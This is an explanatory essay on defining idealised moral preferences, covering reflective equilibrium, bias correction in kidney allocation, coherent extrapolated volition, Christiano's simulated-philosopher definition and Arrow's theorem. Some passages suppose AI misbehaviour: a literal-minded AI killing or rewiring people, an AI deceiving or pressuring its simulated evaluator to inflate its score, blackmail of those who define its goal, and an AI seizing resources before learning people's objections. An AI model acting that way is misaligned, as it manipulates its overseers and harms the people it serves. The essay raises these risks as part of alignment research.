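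Reflective equilibrium allows both kinds of change, but it doesn't determine which to make. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun score each combination of principles and judgments in roughly this way:

score = *a* × fit + *s* × simplicity + *f* × faithfulness.

"Fit" is how well the principles account for the person's current judgments, and "faithfulness" is how closely those judgments match the ones they started with. Suppose the person with the rule about years can keep the simple principle by giving up some judgments, or keep all the judgments by adopting a more complicated principle. We might give the two options these illustrative scores:

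| Option | Fit | Simplicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the simple principle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Keep every judgment | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

With weights of 0.4 for fit, 0.2 for simplicity and 0.4 for faithfulness, the simple principle totals 0.90 and keeping every judgment totals 0.92, so the person should keep every judgment. If we swap the weights for simplicity and faithfulness, the totals become 0.92 and 0.84, and the person should keep the simple principle. We can't determine which weights to use from the judgments themselves.

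In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used computer simulations of this model to test whether people with different starting points would converge. Freivogel reports that the process increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result. A prejudice can also survive the process. If the second doctor judges every case involving B's religion in the same way and accepts a principle that supports those judgments, the principle and judgments already agree, and only the doctor's other beliefs could create a conflict.

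### Removing ignorance, confusion and bias from kidney judgments

The most detailed practical proposal for correcting moral preferences is in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021). The paper describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would like to predict what such a surgeon would decide without these disadvantages.

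They begin by asking the public and medical staff which features of patients should influence the decision and which should not. After removing duplicates, clarifying vague answers and adding features that ethicists consider relevant, they ask new participants to check the list. In their preliminary surveys, the features fell into three groups:

- Nearly everyone thought urgency, time on the waiting list, likely success, age, health, life expectancy and quality of life should count.
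- A large majority wanted a patient's wealth, religion, race, gender, sexual orientation, politics and use of government assistance to make no difference.
- People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants.

The researchers then fit a choice model to each participant's decisions in cases where the relevant features conflict. The participants' own views determine which features the model includes, unlike in most such models. Participants can also flip a coin, which helps show which differences between patients they consider too small to matter.

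The next step is to correct the models. To reduce bias, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would hide the features that most people reject. Other information can still stand in for a hidden feature, as a postal code may for race. They would therefore also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney, and adjust the model if they don't.

To correct for ignorance, Awad, Levine and colleagues suggest testing participants' knowledge or giving them different amounts of information. The second method is better. Suppose 60% of people who know little about dialysis choose A, compared with 70% of those who know a lot. Knowledge might not explain the difference, because well-informed people may be more likely to have a relative on dialysis and to sympathise with patients who have waited. If researchers give the information to a random half of the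 participants, a difference in their choices is much better evidence of its effect. That effect could be substantial, since the paper says that most people have no idea how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long a patient can survive on it. Even so, the experiment would measure only the effect of one leaflet or lecture, and predicting what people would choose with full information would require going far beyond that result.

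To detect confusion, researchers could describe each patient by three, six or nine features. Someone who gives drinking a lot of weight with nine features but little with three may be confused by the longer list. Or they may have a good reason, for example if one of the extra features is that the drinking caused the kidney disease. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that these cases may be hard to tell apart, and that they have not tested all of these methods.

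They argue that such corrections do not impose anyone else's values, because people already accept that ignorance, confusion and bias distort judgment, and criticise others on those grounds. This argument works well for the first doctor. It also works for the second if the doctor agrees that religion should not matter but lets it influence the choice. If the doctor thinks religion should matter, the correction comes from the majority's view. In a society where most people shared the dislike, religion would count as relevant in the same surveys, and the model would keep it.

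This method also cannot settle the contest between A and B, because people disagree about whether dependants should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could leave dependants out, or include them only in the models of people who think they count, but neither option follows from removing ignorance, confusion or bias.

### Can anyone take in all the facts?

A fully informed judge of the kidney case would have to know what it is like to spend five years on dialysis, to depend on someone who may die, and to live another 20 years after a transplant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could gain and compare all such knowledge. Some experiences are hard to understand from a description alone. If the judge lived each life in turn, memories of the earlier lives would prevent the judge from experiencing the next one as a newcomer would. If we erased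 the memories after each life and restored them all at the end, we would have no reason to assume that the judge could cope with them, let alone compare the lives fairly.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that appreciating a life can require a particular character. A trusting person and a suspicious one would experience the same friendship differently, and nobody can be fully both at once. An informed self with a sufficiently different character might also have little authority over the original person. For example, if your informed self no longer cared about your friends, it is unclear why you should take its advice about them.

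These objections are weaker against advice about a particular choice. A doctor can learn a lot about dialysis by talking to patients, without living every possible life. Railton suggests that we could approach full information in small steps, because we often know how learning one more fact would change what someone wants. Lonnie would stop wanting to act on the craving for milk after learning what milk would do. But a formal definition also needs this series of improvements to lead to a definite result.

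In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman gave one reason they might not. The same facts can be presented vividly in words, pictures or diagrams, and people may want different things as a result. A chart of expected survival would draw attention to B's advantage, while a film about A's dependant would draw attention to A's advantage. Even two short descriptions of the same result can produce opposite majority choices, as they did in the disease problem.

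Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting how people would judge a case if they saw it in more than one order or wording. This could remove the influence of happening to see only one version. But showing two versions side by side is also a way of presenting the facts, and Landy and colleagues found that comparing acts directly could reverse people's judgments about them.

The order in which people learn facts could matter too. Represent a person's opinion by a number from 0 (certain that B should get the kidney) to 1 (certain that A should), and suppose they start at 0.5. One fact favours A and moves them halfway to 1. Another favours B and moves them halfway to 0. The results are

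A's fact first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

B's fact first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625.

The person ends up favouring B in the first case and A in the second, although they have learned the same two facts. Repetition, which is part of Brandt's test, would not help. If the person kept hearing the facts in turn, their opinion would eventually swing between 2/3 and 1/3, depending on which they had heard last.

Someone who revised factual beliefs according to the rules of probability would not have this problem, because those rules give the same result in either order. But idealisation also changes what people want and care about, and nobody has shown that those changes must follow the same rules. Railton calls the assumption that order makes no difference in the end "a big 'if'". We could stipulate that order does not affect an ideal reasoner, but we would then have to say what that reasoner concludes. One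 option is to average the results over all possible orders, though ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. Another is to accept only the conclusions that every order would produce, which might leave us with only a partial ranking of the options.

### Why make these corrections?

When we can't read a thermometer properly in dim light, we turn on a lamp, because the thermometer shows a definite temperature whether or not we can see it. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who think our idealised responses are what make things good cannot give this kind of reason for correcting preferences. On their view, there is no independent fact for the responses to get right, so it is unclear why informed responses should count for more than uninformed ones. They could answer that uncorrected preferences sometimes give terrible results, but they would then be judging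 those results by a standard that their definition was meant to supply.

Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information helps people respond to an option as it really is. The first doctor preferred giving the kidney to A over giving it to someone whose body would reject it, but no such patient existed. Correcting the doctor's false belief therefore gives us the doctor's preference about the actual patients. This is a good defence of factual corrections. It gives less support to corrections for a lack of calmness or impartiality, since the second doctor knows exactly what the options are.

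Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid the objection because they treat an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. They can therefore justify their corrections the same way as turning on the lamp. But even a perfectly corrected model would then not define wrongness, and they do not claim that it would.

Some corrections clearly favour one moral view over another. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people to imagine that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in a trolley dilemma, where pushing one person off a footbridge would save five others. When they later judged the ordinary version, 38% thought pushing was acceptable, compared with 24% of those who had not done the exercise. Many people would call this an improvement because the exercise encourages impartiality. But the exercise also favours pushing,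 since someone with an equal chance of being any of the six is more likely to survive if the one person is pushed. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means of saving others could fairly object that the exercise leaves that reason out.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that a person can be idealised in many ways, which could lead to very different values. One might give the person more time, more intelligence, new experiences or different companions. The person's current attitudes can guide the choice between them, but may not determine it. The same difficulty would affect coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to idealise humanity's preferences as a whole. Carlsmith still thinks it worth asking what various idealised selves would say, so long as we treat them as sources of advice and accept that we may have to decide between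 them.

For the second doctor, it matters who chooses the process. The doctor might choose one that leaves the prejudice untouched, while a process guaranteed to remove it would rely on somebody else's view that the prejudice was wrong. Most of us would gladly rely on that view, but a definition that does so uses a moral judgment to select the preferences from which it was supposed to derive morality.

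### What happens when people learn more

Researchers can't fully inform anyone, but they can test whether some information changes people's judgments. In 1976, the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite an experiment by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar, published the same year, as confirming this. Marshall made an exception for people who supported the penalty as retribution. Evidence about deterrence would presumably be less likely to persuade them, since their reason does not depend on it.

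The change may not last. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: A Panel Study* (Robert Bohm and colleagues, 1993) reported that the opinions of students who had taken a college course on the death penalty returned close to where they started within two or three years. Perhaps the students forgot what they had learned, or perhaps the people around them influenced them again. A definition based on informed preferences would count their opinions at the end of the course, but someone could reasonably argue that their later opinions were the settled ones.

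Giving both sides the same information doesn't always bring them closer together. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, two studies with opposite findings on whether it deterred murder. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the students reported that their views had become more extreme. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found the same shift toward more extreme views when people described how their attitudes had changed, but not when the researchers compared their attitudes before and after. The students' uneven treatment of the evidence is therefore better established than its effect on their views.

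Arguments tend to have little effect on people's decisions about moral dilemmas. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues asked people to decide a dilemma, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both. People who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people kept their original decision whichever reasons they saw. People also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than the reasons against it.

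A counterexample can weaken people's support for a moral principle. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the option with the best total outcome. People who had considered it agreed less with the general principle of maximising good outcomes, and the change persisted for several hours. This is a small step of the kind Rawls described, in which a judgment about a case leads someone to revise a principle. The study doesn't show whether they were right to revise the principle instead of the judgment.

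Longer teaching can affect both judgment and conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus receipts showed that the share of food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students who heard a 50-minute talk about meat's effects on health and the climate were still buying less meat three years later.

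The class on eating meat changed students' minds without bringing them closer together. If 29% of students agree with a statement, the chance that two random students differ is 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 41%. If 43% agree, the chance is about 49%. A persuasive argument for a minority view will increase disagreement until half the population holds that view. Researchers who stopped at that point might conclude that reflection drives people apart, even if everyone would have agreed after hearing more.

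Discussion in mixed groups has produced some of the largest changes. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five political issues in small groups, with balanced briefing materials and experts to question. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. These were views about policy, so the change may have come partly from learning facts and partly from a change in values.

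The result of a discussion depends on who takes part. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged discussions of climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in two cities in Colorado. Residents of liberal Boulder talked with each other, as did residents of conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with each other, but the views of the two cities moved further apart. So if we define a person's idealised preference as what they would think after discussing the question, we have to specify whom they would discuss it with.

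## Attempts to write a complete formal definition

A complete definition would have to settle in advance such questions as whose preferences count, what people learn, how long they think and whom they talk to. Most people who have tried to write one wanted a goal for a very powerful AI. They worried that such a system would follow its instructions exactly, even where any person would see that the instructions were mistaken.

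Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrate the danger with a genie that enforces any moral principle literally and throughout the universe. If we told it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If we told it to satisfy people's desires, which conflict, it might rewire every brain to want only to lie on the ground. In the kidney case, it could give the organ to either patient and make everyone want that result. They recommend starting from what people would want under better conditions, since people who understood the genie's plan would presumably reject it.

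### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they could see inside the fridge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses this example to explain the idea behind the best-known proposal. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want under four conditions:

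| If we... | Example |
|---|---|
| knew more | A doctor learns that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples |
| thought faster | A doctor sees at once what another week of thought would have shown |
| were more the people we wished we were | A doctor who is ashamed of a prejudice no longer has it |
| had grown up farther together | Doctors who disagree have influenced each other for many years |

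The input is information about everyone alive, perhaps including the complete state of their brains. The AI predicts what people would want under these conditions, then acts on the wishes that cohere. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it more cautious:

- Spread is unpredictability. A doctor might end up favouring A or B depending on events that the AI can't foresee.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A doctor might object whichever patient got the kidney.
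- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Some wishes would make sense after a sentence, some after years of education, and some never.

Coherence depends on how many people share a wish and on how strongly and clearly they hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open or shut down safely.

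Yudkowsky defends including everyone by imagining that religious extremists are writing the definition and asking what advice we would give them. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless, because they would say the same to us. At most, either side could expect the other to agree to correct for its own possible errors and consult all of humanity. This is a good argument for people who already suspect they may be wrong, but it gives no reason to include everyone to someone who is certain of their view and has the power to impose it.

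The proposal leaves out the extrapolation, which Yudkowsky calls "something complicated". It doesn't specify how much smarter people should become, how long they should develop, or how to measure the strength of a wish. For the 10% to balance the 60%, each person in the smaller group must count six times as much as each person in the larger one, and there is no scale for checking whether they do. LessWrong's short summary, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes an AI that repeats the prediction and finds which desires converge. Nobody has shown that this process would settle on a single result, and Carlsmith's argument about idealisation gives a reason to doubt it.

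Yudkowsky answers that the first version only has to be good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that its rules about coherence might interfere with that replacement by making large revisions too hard. He thought the rules belonged, if anywhere, in a description of a pleasant future society rather than in the procedure for choosing one.

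Self-replacement helps with mistakes that the first version can detect. But two different first versions might lead to final procedures that call for no further replacement yet give the kidney to different patients. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility and would be content with any satisfactory endpoint. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good future, but a definition of the good can't depend on which version a programmer happened to write. The choice of whom to consult raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Someone who thinks that chimpanzees' interests already count would deny that humans are entitled to decide.

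### Aiming at moral rightness directly

One alternative the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014) is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Nobody then has to decide whose wishes count or how far to extrapolate them. If humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be cruel, the AI would not follow them.

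This instruction fails if there are no moral facts, or if the phrase "morally right" is too unclear to refer to any. It could also succeed with results most of us would hate. If the right thing is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everything, including us, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently.

Bostrom therefore suggests the weaker instruction to choose, among the morally permissible acts, the one that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer. The AI should shut down if it finds that the instruction has no clear meaning or that there are no moral facts. Under this instruction, people's extrapolated wishes determine which patient gets the kidney only if giving it to either one is permissible.

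Both instructions avoid equating the good with anyone's preferences, but only by leaving the moral words undefined. A model of moral preferences could help the AI understand how people use those words, though the AI would still have to do the moral philosophy.

### Christiano's simulated philosopher

Christiano (2012) tried to write a fully precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right values instead of listing them. Christiano did not think this definition solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

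Christiano's definition works roughly as follows:

1. Record a large amount of data about one person's brain. Let *H* be the mathematical model that a search through all possible models would pick as the best explanation of the data.
2. Let *T* be an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. Mathematicians already have exact definitions of such machines.
3. Let *H* use *T* for as long as *H* likes. *H* could create a pleasant place to live, add copies of itself or other simulated people, and spend millions of years on moral philosophy with them.
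4. *H* eventually returns a number, *U*. The AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

*H* can use *T* to work out what happens in a world that contains the AI, so the number can depend on what the AI does. If the AI gives the kidney to A, *H* can examine the consequences and return a high or low number accordingly. Before answering, *H* has to resolve everything philosophers disagree about, including how to combine the wishes of different people.

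The definition is exact even though nobody could ever run the calculation. For comparison, 7 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can write it out. But we know its last digit is 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of four. Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about *U* in the same way. It could not calculate *U*, but it might be confident that *H* would disapprove of torture.

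The definition is exact except that the calculation never returns a number if *H* accidentally starts a program on *T* that never stops. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal, Christiano suggests stopping any program that runs for more than, say, a million years. But *H* may eventually need longer calculations than any fixed limit allows. Another participant proposes giving *T* the power to tell which programs stop. Turing proved that no ordinary computer could do that, even with unlimited time, so the definition would then be uncomputable in principle and not just in practice.

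### Reading values from the brain

Mitchell Porter objects in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that Christiano has specified how to delegate the problem but not how to solve it. To build an AI friendly to a tiny worm, we would study how the worm makes decisions, work out what it is trying to achieve, and decide how to combine the goals of many worms. Porter thinks we should approach humans the same way, but also idealise their decision procedure by its own standards. Christiano's defence is that humanity may not have time to finish the philosophy before it builds powerful AI, so it makes sense to leave as much of it as possible to someone with more time.

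June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is close to what Porter asked for. Ku wrote it as a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited power and outlined it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it.

The program begins by looking for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out. Let *b* be a brain's present state, *N*(*b*) its next state, and *f* a translation from brain states into beliefs, preferences and decisions. If *D* is one step of the decision algorithm, then

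*f*(*N*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

The result must be the same whether we let the brain run and then translate its state, or translate the state first and then run the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku prefers one that summarises the brain's behaviour compactly, explains as much of it as possible, has coherent beliefs and chooses effective means to its goals. The last two requirements are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

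Next, the program works out what each person would value by their own higher-order standards, which are their standards for deciding what to value. It simulates every way the person's thinking could continue and gives more weight to continuations that satisfy those standards, that are likely, and in which the person remains recognisably the same. Take the doctor who dislikes patient B's religion, and suppose for illustration that we score each continuation on the three criteria and multiply:

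| Continuation | Meets own standards | Same person | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and drops the prejudice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
| Joins a group that shares it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.120 |

The doctor will probably join the group, but the program gives more weight to the continuation in which the doctor reflects. A simulation of the whole person, like Christiano's, would include the prejudice. Ku sees leaving it out as a major advantage of extracting only the person's reasoning about values.

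Finally, the program translates each person's values into preferences about the outside world and combines them into a compromise, which becomes the AI's goal.

One reader asked how the program can tell a distortion from a genuine value, since what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste. Ku replied that a change in someone's values is a distortion if it comes from anything other than satisfying their own higher-order standards. This makes the definition precise, but if the doctor's standards approve of the prejudice, the program will keep it. Ku doesn't believe that every possible agent shares the same norms, and expects some differences even between humans.

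Another reader found a gap in the mathematics. The program ranked outcomes but did not measure how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes. The mistake is fixable, and the reader could find it because Ku's definition was precise enough to check, whereas "what we would want if we knew more" is too vague to contain such an error.

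### Values as products of evolution

In late 2025, Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* started instead from evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain behaviour by the selection pressures on our ancestors. Dearnaley defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include individual wants, such as food and pleasant surroundings, and the moral intuitions that help people live in groups, such as a sense of fairness.

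The input is therefore a theory of human evolution, and researchers or AIs would have to complete most of it. The output is a partial ordering that ranks human extinction as terrible and permits any utility function that agrees with it on such clear cases. It gives little guidance on questions where societies differ, and it would probably not rank patient A against patient B, because an evolved concern for fairness could favour either.

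Dearnaley admits that much of the field still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. Even a finished theory would leave some decisions open. For example, people evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and now it makes many of them ill. The theory would not settle whether an AI should respect the craving or the preference people would have if they had evolved among supermarkets. Dearnaley falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition, extended to what we would want if we were "more evolved". One critic pointed out that this makes the proposal look more like a version of Yudkowsky's than an alternative to it, and Dearnaley largely accepted this.

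Another critic objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe. Dearnaley replied that in a world of nuclear weapons and global trade, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. That is a good reason to overcome tribalism, but it rests on present dangers, not on what humans evolved to prefer.

The same tension appears in Dearnaley's discussion of AI. Many people feel that any sentient being's suffering would matter, even an artificial one's. Dearnaley calls it a maladaptive mistake to give moral weight to an AI that people built and could have designed to care only about human welfare. This intuition should count if human values are the intuitions people have, but if they are whatever is adaptive, many other intuitions may have to be discarded too. Dearnaley presents the warning as practical advice for avoiding extinction and explicitly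 makes no claim about what is really right, so the proposal defines human values without defining the good.

### When the simulated thinkers go wrong

Christiano's definition relies heavily on one simulated person, *H*. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* compares *H* to someone kidnapped and told to spend the rest of their life on a moral question, and says that after ten years such a person might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that *H* has unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making a comfortable home and finding some company.

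This removes the loneliness but creates other dangers. *H* could become absorbed in artificial pleasures and put off the work indefinitely. To build a good community, *H* would have to design a society of simulated people and keep everyone's values from drifting, including *H*'s own, before anyone was there to help. Small early decisions could also have large effects on the final answer. Starting with a group of people who know and check each other would reduce some of these risks, but someone would have to choose the group.

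The AI might also influence *H*. Its goal is a high *U*, and the easiest way to get one may be to make *H* return a high number for a bad reason. If *H* runs a copy of the AI on *T* to see what it would do, the copy could try to persuade or deceive *H*. The real AI never contacts *H*, but it can still benefit from being the kind of AI whose copy would do this. *H* could refuse all input from the AI and never run anything like it, but *H* has to understand what the AI does in order to judge it. Christiano thinks that *H* could safely examine the AI after becoming wise and powerful enough. On this view, the definition works only if *H* is careful until then.

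Threats are another form of influence. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports a new objection to the approach, which Christiano agreed was serious. The post withholds the details, but the comments discuss agents that use blackmail to control an AI or the people whose judgments define its goal.

### Checking the result

We would want to look at the answer before an AI acted on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. But a good outcome might horrify the judge. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might welcome the end of slavery but recoil from interracial marriage, as even most abolitionists would have done. With a veto, that person might have blocked moral progress.

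The judge could also be right to be horrified. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that follows each infant's own wishes so literally that infants never grow into ordinary human beings. The judge would see grieving parents and read sophisticated arguments that this was best, but couldn't tell from these whether the procedure had made a terrible mistake or discovered something that people today can't appreciate. More explanation would help if the judge could follow it and it wasn't manipulative.

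Ordinary predictions are much easier to check. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a program that asks a person for help with 1% of questions and predicts what they would have said for the rest. Over 10,000 questions, that gives about 100 real answers to compare with the predictions. The comparison would show whether the program misunderstood the person's present judgments, but not whether it was right about the conclusions they would reach after a million years, because nobody could ask them.

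### People inside the calculation

A simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's moral thinking might also reproduce their experiences. If so, running Christiano's calculation would create people who could suffer. *H* would face the same problem inside the calculation. *H* might want to simulate the Earth to judge the consequences of the AI's actions, but an accurate simulation would include every war and illness. A decent person might refuse to run it, and would then have to judge those consequences without it.

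The usual reply is that the AI only reasons about the calculation's result, without anyone running it, just as we can find the last digit of a huge number without writing out the others. This is convincing for simple conclusions, such as that *H* would oppose torture. For less clear-cut questions, the AI might have to predict *H*'s thoughts in so much detail that it would effectively be simulating *H*. The point at which reasoning about a person becomes simulating one depends on what makes something conscious, which is one of the questions *H* was supposed to answer.

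*H* might also realise that nobody is running the calculation. Christiano says this discovery would change a person's views about whether hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, *H* might ask the AI to serve *H* and the other simulated people instead of real people.

### Acting on an answer nobody knows

An AI can act on a definition without knowing its result, much as a doctor can choose a treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano defines the value of an action as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose it has two hypotheses about how the person would rate each use of the kidney from 0 to 1:

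| | Probability | Give it to A | Give it to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The expected values are

A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69.

The AI gives the kidney to B, even though the person would probably have preferred A, because choosing A could be a much worse mistake. The calculation is simple once the AI has the numbers, but in a contested case its best evidence for them may be how thoughtful people judge such cases now.

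A second objection is that an exact definition can be useless as a guide. One could replace the brain data in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The AI would then have to search through all possible data for the set that matches the code, and continue as before. The definition would still pick out the same person and the same number, but an AI that could not recover the data could not learn from the definition that *H* dislikes torture.

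The original definition at least contains the data, but an AI with limited computing power might be unable to build a usable model of a human from brain scans. Christiano suggests that it could learn from the models people have of each other, or ask people directly. But to ask a useful question, it would first have to connect the mathematical object *H* with the people around it. Until it did, it might gather as many resources as possible for the calculation, and harm people before learning that *H* would object.

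Christiano later reformulated the definition, mainly because he doubted whether an AI could reason about something so abstract. He also worried that people in such a strange situation might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In a 2021 report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, he replaced the simulated philosopher with people living in futures that the AI could bring about. A person today leaves the judgment to someone they trust more, such as themselves after another day of thought. That person can pass it on again, and someone far along the chain evaluates how things have gone. The AI mostly has to predict ordinary people, which it would need to do anyway.

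Some of the old problems return in a milder form. The chain may lead to futures that the AI considers very unlikely and therefore predicts badly. The people at the end may also have an interest in the answer, because if they grow wiser and realise that something in their past was a serious mistake, saying so could lead the AI to choose a future in which they never exist.

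## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Suppose we knew everyone's moral preferences exactly and had corrected them in whatever way we thought right. Some people hope the corrected preferences would converge. If they didn't, we would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking.

Voting, the obvious way to combine people's preferences, can produce circular preferences, just as counting the points in favour of patients P, Q and R did for one person. Three doctors might each rank the same patients by a different feature: years of life gained (P, Q, R), dependants (Q, R, P) or time on the waiting list (R, P, Q). Each doctor's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

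### Arrow's theorem

In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. In its modern form, his theorem covers every rule that works only from people's rankings of three or more options. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Taking the median view, which needs everyone's views to fit on one scale |
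| A full ranking | The result is complete and transitive | Majority voting on each pair, which can go in a circle |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the result | Following a fixed ranking, such as one from a sacred text |
| Independence | The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how people order X and Y | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking |
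| No dictator | No single person's ranking always prevails | Following the chief surgeon |

Few people would accept a dictator or overrule a unanimous population. Giving up the first condition sometimes works well. If the only question is how much weight to give waiting time, and everyone prefers weights closer to their own favourite, then the median favourite beats any other weight in a majority vote. But the three doctors disagree about which features matter at all, so their views don't fit on one scale. We could also give up completeness and rank one patient above another only when everyone does, but this would leave nearly every disputed case undecided.

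The Borda count violates independence. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that we can apply to kidneys. Half the voters rank five patients X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. Each voter gives a patient one point for every patient ranked lower. Taking one voter from each half, X gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and Y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so X wins. If U and V then receive kidneys elsewhere and only three patients remain, X gets 2 + 0 = 2 points and Y gets 1 + 2 = 3, so Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. In effect, the count treats the number of patients between X and Y as a sign of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other, which is a poor measure because it depends on who else is on the list.

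Eckersley suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that we can't compare preferences between people and that a voting rule must give voters no reason to lie. The first point is right, since the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The second assumption belongs instead to a related theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s.

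### Adding up utilities

If we could measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, we could use more than their rankings. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this that many people have taken as an argument for adding up utilities. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, as in the lottery method for measuring utilities, and that society's ranking works the same way. It also assumes that society respects unanimity, so that if everyone prefers one gamble to another, or finds them equally good, society does too. Social value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

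*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

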